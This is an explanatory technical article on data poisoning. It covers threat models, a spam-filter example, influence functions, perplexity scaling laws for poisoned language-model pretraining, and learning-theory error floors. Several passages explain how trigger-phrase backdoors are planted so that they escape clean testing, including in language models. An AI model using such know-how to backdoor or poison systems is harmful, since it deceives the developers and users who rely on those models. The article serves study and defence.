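# How errors from poisoned training data reach test-time performance, and how they can be bounded

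## What poisoning is and what a bound on its effect says

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of some of a machine-learning model's training examples to change how the model behaves in use. It differs from evasion, in which an attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises the input, for instance by misspelling suspicious words in a spam message. Because poisoning happens during training, its effects can last as long as the model does.

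Adversaries can poison training data because developers gather it from places they do not control, such as web pages and users' reports. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, by buying expired web domains that the collection indexes. A bound on the harm from such a share depends on what the adversary may change, which error is measured, and whether the bound has to hold for all data or only for the dataset at hand.

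### From data to error

A learner is the whole training procedure, seen as a function. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, write it as θ = M(D): a dataset D goes in, and out come the parameters θ, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. For a neural network, M is usually a long loop. The developer picks a loss function, which scores how far a prediction lies from the right label, and the loop looks for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

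θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × (average gradient over the batch),

where α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The examples act on the parameters only through that average, and this is where poison gets in.

Suppose a share η of the training examples comes from a poison distribution Q and the rest from the clean distribution P. Training then minimizes (1−η)L_P + ηL_Q, a weighted average of the clean loss and the poison loss. This average has a different minimum from the clean loss, so training ends at different parameters. In a spam filter, for example, this moves the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and some messages end up on the other side of it. If such messages occur in real use, the error rate changes. However, a shift in the parameters changes no prediction if no message lies near the boundary, and a changed prediction affects the average error only in proportion to how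 often such messages arrive.

### Risk and the rules a learner can choose from

Clean risk is a model's expected loss on fresh, uncorrupted data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, clean risk is the error rate. The poison count k is the number of training examples the adversary may add, remove or change, and the poison share is η = k/n, where n is the size of the training set.

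Some of a model's error is not caused by poison, so researchers often subtract a baseline. Learning theorists fix a hypothesis class, the set of rules against which they judge the learner, and define excess risk as clean risk minus the lowest clean risk any rule in the class attains. Experimenters don't know that minimum, so they usually use a matched model trained on clean data as the baseline. A problem is realizable if some rule in the class has zero clean risk. Agnostic learning does not assume that such a rule exists. Spam filtering is agnostic in practice, partly because two people can label the same newsletter differently.

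The size of the class also matters. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "spam if the message has more than t links" can label a single message with three links either way, depending on t. But no t labels one message as spam and another with more links as legitimate, so d = 1. Linear rules over p word counts have d = p + 1. A richer class can fit more complicated mail, but it also leaves more inputs whose labels depend on only a few training examples.

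### What the adversary may do

A threat model specifies precisely what the adversary knows, what it may change and what it wants. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) exactly defines the threat models in the first four rows below. The last row is a case of the bounded perturbations that Sosnin and colleagues define.

| The adversary may | Clean set S and poisoned set S′ | Largest set difference at k = 20 |
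|---|---|---|
| add examples | S′ holds all of S and at most k more | 20 |
| remove examples | S′ is S with at most k missing | 20 |
| replace examples | same size; at most k entries differ in any way | 40 |
| change labels only | same inputs; at most k labels differ | 40 |
| nudge inputs, keep labels | at most k inputs move, each by no more than a fixed distance | 40 |

Changing an example's label or slightly changing its input is a way of replacing the example, so a guarantee against k replacements covers both. Clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, are harder to spot because each poisoned example still looks right to a person checking it.

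The last column matters when comparing papers. Some authors measure the budget by the symmetric difference between the two sets, which Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, describe as the least number of insertions and removals that turns one set into the other. A replacement therefore counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, and so does a changed label, as Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their voting method can guarantee its classification of at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, against nine insertions or deletions, which is enough to cover only four replacements.

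Adversaries also differ in when they act, as Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) stressed in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. An oblivious adversary commits before anyone draws the sample. In the replacement model, it chooses a distribution that differs from the clean one by at most η in total variation distance (no event's probability moves by more than η), and the learner then draws n examples from that distribution. An adaptive adversary sees the n examples drawn and then alters up to ηn of them. Someone who plants pages and waits for a web crawler is close to oblivious, while an insider who can edit the finished dataset is adaptive.

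Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an adversary gains little from seeing the sample if the learner can collect more data. Any method that works on n examples against the oblivious adversary works almost as well on n examples picked at random from a larger sample that the adaptive adversary has corrupted. The proof requires the larger sample to have on the order of n⁴ examples, which is a trillion messages when n is 1,000. Some increase is unavoidable, so the two adversaries still differ for someone with one fixed dataset. In one task that Blanc and Valiant construct, estimating how many of m possible values a uniform distribution takes, roughly √m examples suffice against oblivious deletion, but roughly m are needed against adaptive deletion.

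Adversaries also differ in what else they know. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who have only the training data, those who also know the model and the training procedure, and those who have all of this and the test data. Proofs tend to assume a well-informed adversary, because a bound that holds against such an adversary also holds against one who knows less.

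### One spam filter, three harms

Suppose an adversary wrote 20 of the 1,000 messages used to train a spam filter, so k = 20 and η = 2%. Suppose also that a filter trained on only the other 980 would misclassify 3% of new mail.

The adversary may simply want to raise the filter's average error. This is hard to do with 20 messages, because the rule has to change for a large part of the mail, and for ordinary words hundreds of honest messages counteract the poisoned ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) asks how someone who controls 1% of the data could cause a 10% increase in test error.

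Targeting one sender is much easier. Suppose a supplier sends 0.2% of all mail, so the honest training data contain about two of its messages. The adversary puts the supplier's address on all 20 poisoned messages and labels them spam. Poison is still 2% of the dataset, but it now makes up 20 of the 22 messages from that address, or 91%. A filter that gives each address its own weight will probably send the supplier's mail to the spam folder. Even if it misjudges all of that mail, the overall error rate rises from 3% to at most 3.2%. In a test on 1,000 fresh messages, that is about two extra mistakes, too few to notice when chance alone typically moves the count by five.

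Targeted error, strictly defined, is the probability that the model errs on a test input the adversary saw before corrupting the data. The supplier's mail is a slightly broader target because it is a small group of inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes such aims with two distributions, one where the adversary wants the model to fail and another where the adversary wants its accuracy to stay the same.

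The remaining harm needs a trigger, a feature the adversary places in both the training data and the test-time input. Suppose 20 spam messages labelled legitimate all contain the phrase "violet harbour invoice", which no honest correspondent ever writes. All the evidence about that phrase is then poisoned, so the adversary can later paste it into any spam message and have a good chance of getting through. This is a backdoor, and it is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the adversary chose. Clean risk may not change at all, and a test on honest mail, however large, cannot expose the backdoor because honest mail never contains the phrase.

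Average and targeted error differ in the order of maximizing over corruptions and averaging over test inputs. For average error, the adversary picks one corrupted dataset and the loss is then averaged over test inputs: max over S′ of E[loss]. For targeted error, as Gao and colleagues define it, the adversary picks a new corruption for each test input: E[max over S′ of loss]. Choosing after seeing the input can only help the adversary, so targeted error is at least as large as average error, and a limit on it also limits average error under the same threat model. A limit on average error does not limit targeted error in the same way. A guarantee that clean risk stays below 4% still allows total failure on any group that makes up less than 4% of the mail. Neither measure covers triggered messages, because they do not come from the clean distribution.

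### Theorems, certificates and laws

Different kinds of results about poisoning support different conclusions. A worst-case theorem covers every distribution. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved one in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* for an adversary who sees both the training sample and the test example and can alter a fraction η of the sample. If the sample has at least 1/η examples, then for any class of VC dimension d there is a randomized learner whose excess error is at most of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, for every distribution and every such adversary. Conversely, for every learner there is a distribution on which some adversary forces an excess error of about that size.

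Before collecting any data, a user can conclude that in this setting, cutting the poison share to a quarter roughly halves the unavoidable loss. But the guarantee applies to the learner in the proof, not to whatever filter the user runs, and the lower bound does not show that real mail is one of the hard distributions. The constants can also be too large for the bound to be useful. The explicit upper bound is 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)), which is about 25 for d = 1 and η = 2%. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for the spam filter. It drops below 1 only when dη is under about four in a million.

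A certificate gives a definite answer, but only about one case. The most common kind proves that, for a given dataset, learner and input, no corruption within the budget changes the prediction. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* works through a toy case with 13 points, each a number coloured white or black. The learner picks the best single cut, which is "at most 10". Seven of the nine points on that side are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. Suppose an attacker may have added up to two of the 13 points. The honest dataset is then what remains after deleting the attacker's points, which gives 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 candidates. One could retrain on all 92, but the paper's tool, Antidote, analyses them together. It shows that the same cut stays among the best and that the white share on that side lies between 5/7 and 1. White is therefore the majority in every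 case, which proves that the attacker could not have changed the prediction.

The user may conclude that two inserted points did not decide this prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, since wrong predictions can be certified too. Evaluations therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given poison count. A missing certificate is weak evidence of danger, because these methods are sound but incomplete, meaning that they prove only true guarantees but miss some. A certificate may also depend on further conditions. Those of Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the examples, the starting parameters and the training settings stay fixed, whereas Gao and colleagues allow the adversary to reorder the data. A certificate for one message also does not carry over to the same message with a trigger phrase added.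 Certificates can also cover a total, such as the number of errors on a fixed test set, which is one possible quantity in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026).

Laws describe typical degradation, and researchers either fit them to experiments or derive them from a model of training. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) did both in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained language models on partly corrupted text, paired each with a clean model of the same design and training length, and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cη^a, where η is the poison share and a was not a whole number. They also proved that if the training objective varies smoothly enough with η around a well-behaved clean optimum, the increase should generally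 scale as η², so doubling the poison share would quadruple it. The mismatch suggests that some assumption of the smooth theory fails in real training.

A fitted law lets a user estimate the damage from similar poison in a similar model, but it is not an upper bound. Halder and colleagues found that both C and a changed with model size and training time, and they warn that the law may not extend to very small shares. Their curves also come from random poison, and an adversary who chooses the examples carefully could do more damage. A law for clean perplexity does not estimate how well a backdoor works, which requires separate measurements, such as the trends that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fits to attack success rates.

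## How a small share of bad data shifts parameters, predictions and average loss

When the poison share η is small, a short calculation shows how far the minimum of the mixture loss, (1−η)L_P + ηL_Q, is from the minimum of the clean loss, L_P, and how much harm this shift causes. It also shows why poison that hardly changes the average loss can change a particular prediction much more.

### The size of the shift

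Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimize the clean loss L_P. The gradient of L_P is zero at θ₀, but the gradient of the poison loss L_Q there, g = ∇L_Q(θ₀), usually is not, so the poison moves the parameters away from θ₀. After a small move δ, the clean gradient is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of L_P at θ₀, its matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian measures how sharply the clean loss curves upward in each direction, which determines how strongly that loss pulls the parameters back toward θ₀.

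The mixture has its minimum where the two pulls cancel, at (1−η)Hδ + ηg ≈ 0. Dropping terms of order η² leaves

θ_η − θ₀ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g,

where θ_η minimizes the mixture and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The same pull moves the parameters a long way in a direction where the clean loss is nearly flat, and only a little where it is steep.

Now let R be the clean risk and G its Hessian at θ₀. After a move δ, R changes by a slope term, ∇R(θ₀)ᵀδ, plus a curvature term, ½δᵀGδ. (The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number.) If θ₀ also minimizes R, the slope term is zero, and inserting the shift gives

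R(θ_η) − R(θ₀) ≈ (η²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

The average loss therefore changes roughly in proportion to η². Let f(θ) be the model's output on one input, such as the spam score of one message. The parameters θ₀ generally don't minimize f, so unlike for the average loss, the first-order term usually isn't zero. The output changes by about −η∇fᵀH⁻¹g, which doubles when the poison share doubles.

Consider estimating a mean by least squares, where the loss on a point x is ½(θ−x)². If half the clean data lie at −1 and half at 1, the best clean estimate is 0, with an average loss of 0.5. The clean loss has Hessian H = 1, and a poisoned point at 10 has gradient g = −10 at that estimate, so a poisoned share η moves the estimate to 10η. Doubling the share from 2% to 4% doubles the shift in the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 and quadruples the increase in average clean loss from 0.02 to 0.08.

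With 2% poison, the loss on the points at −1 rises from 0.5 to 0.72, and the loss on the points at 1 falls to 0.32. These changes of +0.22 and −0.18 are each about ten times the change in the average loss, because the drop on one half of the data cancels most of the rise on the other. The same poison is therefore far more useful to an adversary who cares only about the points at −1 than to one who wants to raise the average. The damage also grows with the poison's distance. If the poison is at 100 instead of 10, a 2% share moves the estimate to 2 and adds 2 to the average loss. The median does not depend on how far out the poison lies.

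The approximation fails when poison is concentrated where clean data are scarce. In the spam filter example, the adversary wrote 20 of the 1,000 training messages, all with one supplier's address. If the filter fits a score for each sender by least squares, with legitimate messages labelled 0 and spam labelled 1, the clean curvature for the supplier's score is 0.002, because the supplier sends only 0.2% of honest mail. The poison has a gradient of −1, so the formula gives a shift of 0.02/0.002 = 10, though the maximum score is 1. The score that exactly minimizes the loss is 0.91, roughly the poison's share of the messages from that address.

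In the extreme case, no honest message contains the trigger phrase. The clean loss is then completely flat in that direction, so H has no inverse and a small η no longer guarantees a small shift. This fits the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdoors depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share.

### Influence functions

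If Q is a single training example, the same formula estimates how much that example affected the model. Statisticians developed such estimates in the 1970s under the name of influence functions, and Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to trace the predictions of machine-learning models back to training examples. The usual version concerns removal. Taking a group W out of the training set changes an output f by about

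∇fᵀH⁻¹ × (sum of the loss gradients of the examples in W),

where H is now the Hessian of the summed training loss. The sign is positive because removal reverses the shift. No retraining is necessary, and the effects add up, so one can compute a score for each example once and sum the scores for any group.

Poisoned examples usually come in groups, and a group can change the model too much for a first-order formula to predict the effect accurately. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier, with five datasets, including one of 4,137 emails for spam detection. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. They chose many of the groups to make the formula fail, for instance by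 putting similar examples together. Even so, ranking the groups by predicted effect gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual effect, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

The formula was much less accurate about the sizes of the effects, which it usually underestimated. One reason is that removing examples also removes the curvature they contributed, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. In the mean example with 2% poison, the formula gives a fall of 0.196 when the poison is removed, and the true fall is 0.2. For the supplier's score, where 20 of 22 messages are poison, it gives a fall of 0.08, and the true fall is 0.91. Someone using the formula to inspect the poisoned filter would therefore see less than a tenth of the poison's effect on the score it changed most. Each of the two honest messages would also have about ten times the influence of a poisoned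 one, in the opposite direction, because the filter fits the poison well and the honest messages badly.

Koh and colleagues found that the tendency to underestimate did not hold for the change in test loss when removing a group lowered that loss, as one would expect from removing poison. They also constructed cases in which the strong rank correlation disappears, so the correlation is not guaranteed beyond the datasets they tried.

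A Newton step gives a better approximation by recomputing the Hessian without the removed group. It is exact for squared loss and was accurate on most of the datasets tested, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) instead adds the next term of the expansion. In a test with logistic regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, this made the estimates for random groups correlate better with the true effects. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) derives a similar correction by assuming that third and higher derivatives of the loss are negligible, which is exact for squared loss but harder to defend for a deep network.

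The theory is also hard to apply to deep networks because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and nobody can invert the full Hessian of a large language model. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian and check the resulting influence scores by retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical test with GPT-2, a small language model. The test retrains the model 100 times, each time on half of the training text, and measures how well the influence scores rank the retrained models' losses on a held-out passage. A method can score perfectly even if it estimates every effect at a tenth of its true size, because rank correlation measures only order.

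Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples are relevant to a given output. They retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion training tokens, and compared three ways of approximating the Hessian. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant to the grammar or fact under test, but they did not always contain it directly, and the proportion that were relevant varied between the two settings. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that the middle attention layers of language models often give more reliable scores than the initial embedding layers, contrary to earlier advice.

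For a language model, influence scores can suggest which training documents to inspect, but they do not bound the combined effect of a group of poisoned documents.

### How clean perplexity rises in language models

The quadratic rule for average loss is easier to test directly, by training models at several poison shares. Halder and colleagues did this with language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained from scratch on web text. The four smaller models were trained on 8.7 to 16.5 billion tokens, and the largest on 39.9 billion, about twice what the paper's formula for the token budget gives.

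Each poisoned example was a short chat in which the user's message contained a trigger, an unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was either random bytes or a French translation of the start of an English document. The researchers inserted these chats at random positions until they made up the chosen share of tokens. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure general degradation. They measured perplexity on text without the trigger.

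The law fitted to the rise in perplexity was Cη^a, with a non-integer a. At the end of the planned training budget, both C and a were higher for larger models. The exponent started near 1, then fell toward 0 during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. The triggers may affect these numbers, since a model can learn to write gibberish only when the unusual character appears, without getting worse at ordinary text. The same share of corrupted text without a trigger could do more damage.

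Poison also takes the place of clean text, so a poisoned model reads less clean data than a clean model trained on the same number of tokens. A study of ordinary low-quality data suggests how large that effect might be. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 27 training runs to fit a law in which loss falls as the 0.0441 power of the information a model has absorbed. Better text carries more information per token, and repetition adds less and less. The law predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters with a mean error of 0.15%. Under this law, losing 2% of the information raises the loss by about 0.09%, and losing 4% raises it by about 0.18%. Dilution is therefore a small but first-order effect, whereas moving the parameters away from a clean minimum does second-order damage. The law does not cover text that teaches the model something harmful.

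### The analyticity barrier

Halder and colleagues prove the quadratic rule in a theorem they call the analyticity barrier. A function is analytic if it equals its power series near a point, which is a strong form of smoothness. They set the gradient of the mixture loss to zero, which gives an equation for θ. Because H is invertible, the equation has exactly one solution near θ₀ for each small η, and that solution is analytic in η. The added risk is then a power series in η with only whole-number powers, and its linear term is zero because θ₀ is a minimum. The leading exponent therefore cannot be a fraction such as 1.3 unless one of the premises fails.

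| Premise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The poison distribution Q stays the same as η changes | An adversary can adapt the poison to its share, and the loss may not vary smoothly with η |
| The losses are averages over whole distributions, as if data were unlimited | With finite data, some parameters depend on only a few examples |
| L_P and L_Q are analytic near θ₀ | A kink in the clean loss can hold the parameters still until η passes a threshold |
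| θ₀ is a minimum of L_P with positive curvature in every direction | The parameters can move much further than in proportion to η |
| The clean risk R is analytic and also has a minimum with positive curvature at θ₀ | A linear term appears, and the exponent can be 1 |
| Training reaches the minimum of the mixture | The result also depends on training time |

An example involving the fourth premise shows how easily a fractional power can arise. Suppose the clean loss is θ⁴/4, which has no curvature at its minimum, and the poison loss is −θ. The mixture has its minimum where (1−η)θ³ = η, so θ is about η^(1/3), and the clean loss rises by about η^(4/3)/4, even though both losses are smooth.

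### Heavy tails and a moving cutoff

Halder and colleagues propose a different way around the barrier, which combines heavy-tailed data with a cutoff that changes with the poison share η. In heavy-tailed data, rare examples take very large values. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds u falls as u^(−q), where a smaller q means a heavier tail. To limit the effect of poison, a learner can clip the data by replacing any value above τ with τ. Clipping also removes part of the clean signal, which biases the estimate by an amount proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). An adversary can still shift the estimate by about ητ by placing all of its examples near τ.

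Raising the cutoff τ preserves more of the clean tail but admits more poison. Take q = 3 and ignore the constants, so that the bias is 1/τ² and the poison's effect is ητ. At η = 0.1%, the two are equal at τ = 10, where each is 0.01. At η = 0.8%, they are equal at τ = 5, where each is 0.04. An eightfold increase in poison therefore makes the error four times as large and the added squared loss 16 times as large, compared with 64 times under the smooth theory.

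The general theorem covers any statistic with a cutoff τ for which the bias falls as τ^(−β) and the poison's effect grows as ητ^γ. If τ grows in proportion to η^(−1/(β+γ)) as η shrinks, the two errors shrink at the same rate and the added risk follows η^a, with a = 2β/(β+γ). With β = q−1 and γ = 1, the exponent a is 2−2/q, or 1.33 at q = 3. As the tail gets lighter, q grows and the exponent approaches 2. Because the right cutoff depends on η, the learner needs to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned.

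### Two exponents in one model

That calculation assumes enough data to estimate every parameter well. To study what happens with less data, Halder and colleagues use what they call the random-coordinate model, a regression problem with P parameters and D examples in which each example carries information about only one randomly chosen parameter. The strength of a clean example follows a heavy-tailed distribution with tail exponent q, and its label has no noise. A poisoned example has ordinary strength, but its label is wrong by an amount proportional to the cutoff τ. The learner clips both the squared inputs and the input-label products before solving the regression.

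Because no example involves two parameters, the problem splits into P separate averages. Each contains 1/φ examples in expectation, where φ = P/D. When P and D are both large, the numbers of clean and poisoned examples for one parameter follow independent Poisson distributions with means (1−η)/φ and η/φ. Halder and colleagues use these distributions to derive an exact formula for the clean risk, then choose the cutoff that minimizes it. The result depends on whether φ or η goes to zero first.

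If φ stays fixed at 0.5, each parameter has two examples on average. With 1% poison, about 2% of the parameters receive a poisoned example. Each of these has little clean data to offset the poison, so it moves by an amount of order τ and its squared error is of order τ². A smaller η reduces the number of affected parameters but not the size of their errors. The added risk has the form Kτ^(−q) + Cητ², where K and C are constants, and choosing the cutoff τ to minimize it makes it proportional to η^(q/(q+2)).

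If φ goes to zero first, there are very many examples per parameter. With 10,000 examples per parameter and 1% poison, about 100 examples per parameter are poisoned. Every parameter then shifts slightly, by order ητ, and the risk grows with the square of that shift plus the clipping bias. The best cutoff again gives the exponent 2−2/q.

| Setting | Added clean risk | Exponent at q = 3 | Effect of cutting the poison share to a tenth |
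|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth theory | η² | 2 | 100 times less damage |
| Many examples per parameter | η^(2−2/q) | 1.33 | 22 times less |
| Few examples per parameter | η^(q/(q+2)) | 0.6 | 4 times less |

Removing most of the poison therefore helps much less when each parameter depends on only a few examples, provided q is above about 1.24. Below that value, the order reverses. In simulations with q between 1.5 and 4, the measured exponents matched both formulas. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of examples per parameter decreased.

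The supplier's score is a small example of the same effect, in which two honest messages contribute to one parameter. The theorem covers only one attack against one learner with a well-chosen cutoff, so it does not establish the worst an adversary could do in this model.

### From regression to language models

The results on the smooth theory, the moving cutoff and the random-coordinate model are all proved. The link to language models is a hypothesis, as Halder and colleagues say.

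Limited training time acts as the cutoff here. If the loss near a late checkpoint is approximately quadratic and the optimizer's step size for each parameter stays fixed, training for a further time T provably learns directions with curvature well above 1/T almost completely and directions with much lower curvature hardly at all. Longer training learns more of the flat directions. This reduces the remaining clean error but increases the poison's effect, because a small pull moves the parameters far in a flat direction. If the remaining clean error falls as T^(−β) and the poison's effect grows as T^γ, balancing the two again gives the exponent 2β/(β+γ).

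The balance produces power laws only if many of the curvatures are near zero and these are distributed in a particular way. Halder and colleagues checked this on one model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. They estimated that the share of directions with curvature below x falls roughly as x^0.3 as x goes to zero. To test whether the decline was a power law, they computed a ratio that should approach 1 if it is and 2 if the decline is faster. The ratio fell from 1.47 to between 1.01 and 1.06 at the smallest curvatures they could resolve. With the paper's neutral choices for the remaining quantities, the value 0.3 gives a predicted exponent of about 1.13.

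This supports one assumption at one model size. The model is also small, and Halder and colleagues believe that a different term dominates in small models, one that is linear in η and comes from a mismatch between the training and evaluation losses. They have not tested their assumptions about how the clean signal and the poison are distributed over the flat directions.

Training time is a harder problem for the explanation. The exponent 2β/(β+γ) appears only if the training time T grows in proportion to η^(−1/(β+γ)) as the poison share η shrinks. In the experiments, however, each curve compares models with different poison shares at the same point in training. To reconcile the two, Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs happen to be about as long as the theory requires. If T is held fixed, their equations give a sum of the form Aη + Bη². When A and B are positive, the slope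 of this sum on a logarithmic plot rises from 1 at small shares to 2 at large ones, so over a limited range it can look like a fractional power even without a heavy tail. With positive A and B, the sum cannot explain the exponents below 1 in the smaller models, but neither can the proposed mechanism at fixed T. For the larger models, runs over a much wider range of poison shares would help to distinguish the sum from a true power law, because only the power law would have a constant slope.

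## The average error no learner can avoid when some data are malicious

A better learner can reduce the damage from poisoned data, but an adversary can force some average error on every learner. To work out how much, learning theorists usually study the realizable case, in which one rule in the class, the target, labels all honest data correctly. If the class has a finite VC dimension, enough honest data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, so any error that remains is due to the adversary.

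### Malicious and nasty noise

Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985. Each training example is clean with probability 1−η, and otherwise an adversary replaces it with any input and any label. The adversary knows the target, the distribution of clean data and all earlier examples, but it cannot choose which examples it gets to replace.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies a more powerful adversary, called nasty, which is adaptive in that it sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number it replaces still averages ηn.

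In the spam filter example, either adversary replaces about 20 of the 1,000 messages. Under malicious noise, there is a 96% chance that both of the supplier's honest messages survive, whereas a nasty adversary can overwrite both and still replace about 18 others. A malicious adversary in effect only adds examples to a slightly smaller honest sample, while a nasty one also removes honest examples of its choice.

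### The floor under malicious noise

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) proved a limit that holds however much data and computing time the learner has. Its method of induced distributions sets up two or more situations with different targets but identical training data.

Suppose two rules in the class agree on all mail except one newsletter, whose text never changes. Rule A classifies it as spam and rule B as legitimate. The newsletter makes up a share p = η/(1−η) of honest mail. If A is the target, honest copies labelled spam make up (1−η)p = η of the training data, and the adversary fills its own share, also η, with copies labelled legitimate. If B is the target, the honest copies are labelled legitimate and the adversary labels its copies spam. Either way, the training data contain a share η of newsletters labelled spam, a share η labelled legitimate,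 and 1−2η of other mail. The learner therefore cannot tell which rule is right, however much data it has. Whichever label it picks is wrong for one of the two targets, and its error is then p, which is 5.3% at η = 5%.

A learner can get arbitrarily close to this floor by empirical risk minimization, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The target disagrees only with the adversary's examples, a share of about η, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most that share. Even if all its disagreements are with honest examples, which make up 1−η of the data, its error rate on them is at most η/(1−η). With enough data, its error rate on fresh mail is close to its error rate on the honest examples.

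Equivalently, a learner that aims for an error of ε can tolerate a noise rate of at most ε/(1+ε). Learning just below that limit takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the noise rate is Δ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. Empirical risk minimization can need as many as dε/Δ². For ε = 5%, d = 100 and Δ = 0.5%, the two formulas give 22,000 and 200,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

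The floor exists because the adversary can concentrate its examples on the newsletter. If chance alone flipped 5% of all labels, correct labels on the newsletter would outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out that the 1993 proof also relies on wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution of honest data. Real mail may contain no newsletter that makes up the right share of the mail and on which two plausible rules disagree, so a particular filter's average error may be below the floor.

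### The floor under nasty noise

A nasty adversary can do the same with a newsletter that makes up 2η of honest mail. It changes the label on half of the copies in the sample, which uses up its budget of η. The learner then sees equal numbers of both labels whichever rule is right, so its error can be as high as 2η, or 10% at η = 5%. A malicious adversary cannot do this, because the examples it can replace are chosen at random and include only a share η of the copies.

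Empirical risk minimization also matches this lower bound. The rule it chooses disagrees with at most a share η of the training data, and in the worst case it is also wrong about all the honest examples that the adversary overwrote, for a total error of 2η.

Neither floor depends on the VC dimension d, but an adversary who knows the test input can force excess error that grows as √(dη). For the spam filter with 2% poison, the floors are 2.04% and 4%.

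### Rules that toss coins

Both arguments assume that the learner must commit to one label for the newsletter. If it instead outputs a rule that tosses a fair coin each time the newsletter arrives, it is wrong only half the time under either target. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the lowest error that such randomized rules can guarantee:

| Adversary | Fixed rule | Randomized rule | At η = 5% |
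|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | η/(1−η) | half of η/(1−η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| nasty, honest distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |
| nasty, honest distribution known | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| nasty, labels only | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

The value 1.5η comes from an adversary that targets two inputs. In Blanc's construction, each input makes up about η of the honest data. The adversary replaces nearly all copies of the first input with copies of the second that have the wrong label. It leaves a few copies of the first, also with the wrong label. The first input now looks like any of a large number of rare inputs, almost all of which have correct labels. The learner is therefore wrong about the first input and can only guess at random on the second, so its error is η + η/2.

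A learner that knew the honest distribution would detect that the first input had almost vanished from the training set. It could also detect this with a large enough sample of unlabelled, uncorrupted inputs. Someone with a trusted archive of unlabelled mail can therefore get a better guarantee than the poisoned training set alone allows.

Coin tosses matter only because a single input is so common. If no input is common, the learner can toss the coins once in advance, separately for each input, and get a fixed rule with about the same error. The lower values in the table therefore also apply to fixed rules when the mail is varied enough, but the learner may have to look outside the original class to reach them. Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise mixes majority votes of up to seven rules, and Blanc proves that mixtures of single rules from the class are not always enough.

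### Why two constants are in print

Kearns and Li's limit on the noise rate is ε/(1+ε), but *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives it as 2ε/(1+2ε). For a target error ε of 5%, the first formula gives 4.8% and the second 9.1%.

The two works define success differently. Kearns and Li let the learner request positive and negative examples separately and require error below ε on each kind. Servedio uses a single distribution over all inputs and requires a total error of at most ε.

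The 1993 proof uses two disputed inputs, u and w. Under one target u is positive and w is negative, and under the other it is the reverse. The positive input makes up a share ε of the positive examples, and the negative input makes up a share ε of the negative examples. A learner that labels both inputs positive is wrong about the negative one under either target, so its error on the negative examples is ε and it fails the 1993 test. But if half of all examples are negative, its total error is only ε/2. If E is this total error, then ε = 2E and ε/(1+ε) becomes 2E/(1+2E), which is probably where the survey's constant comes from.

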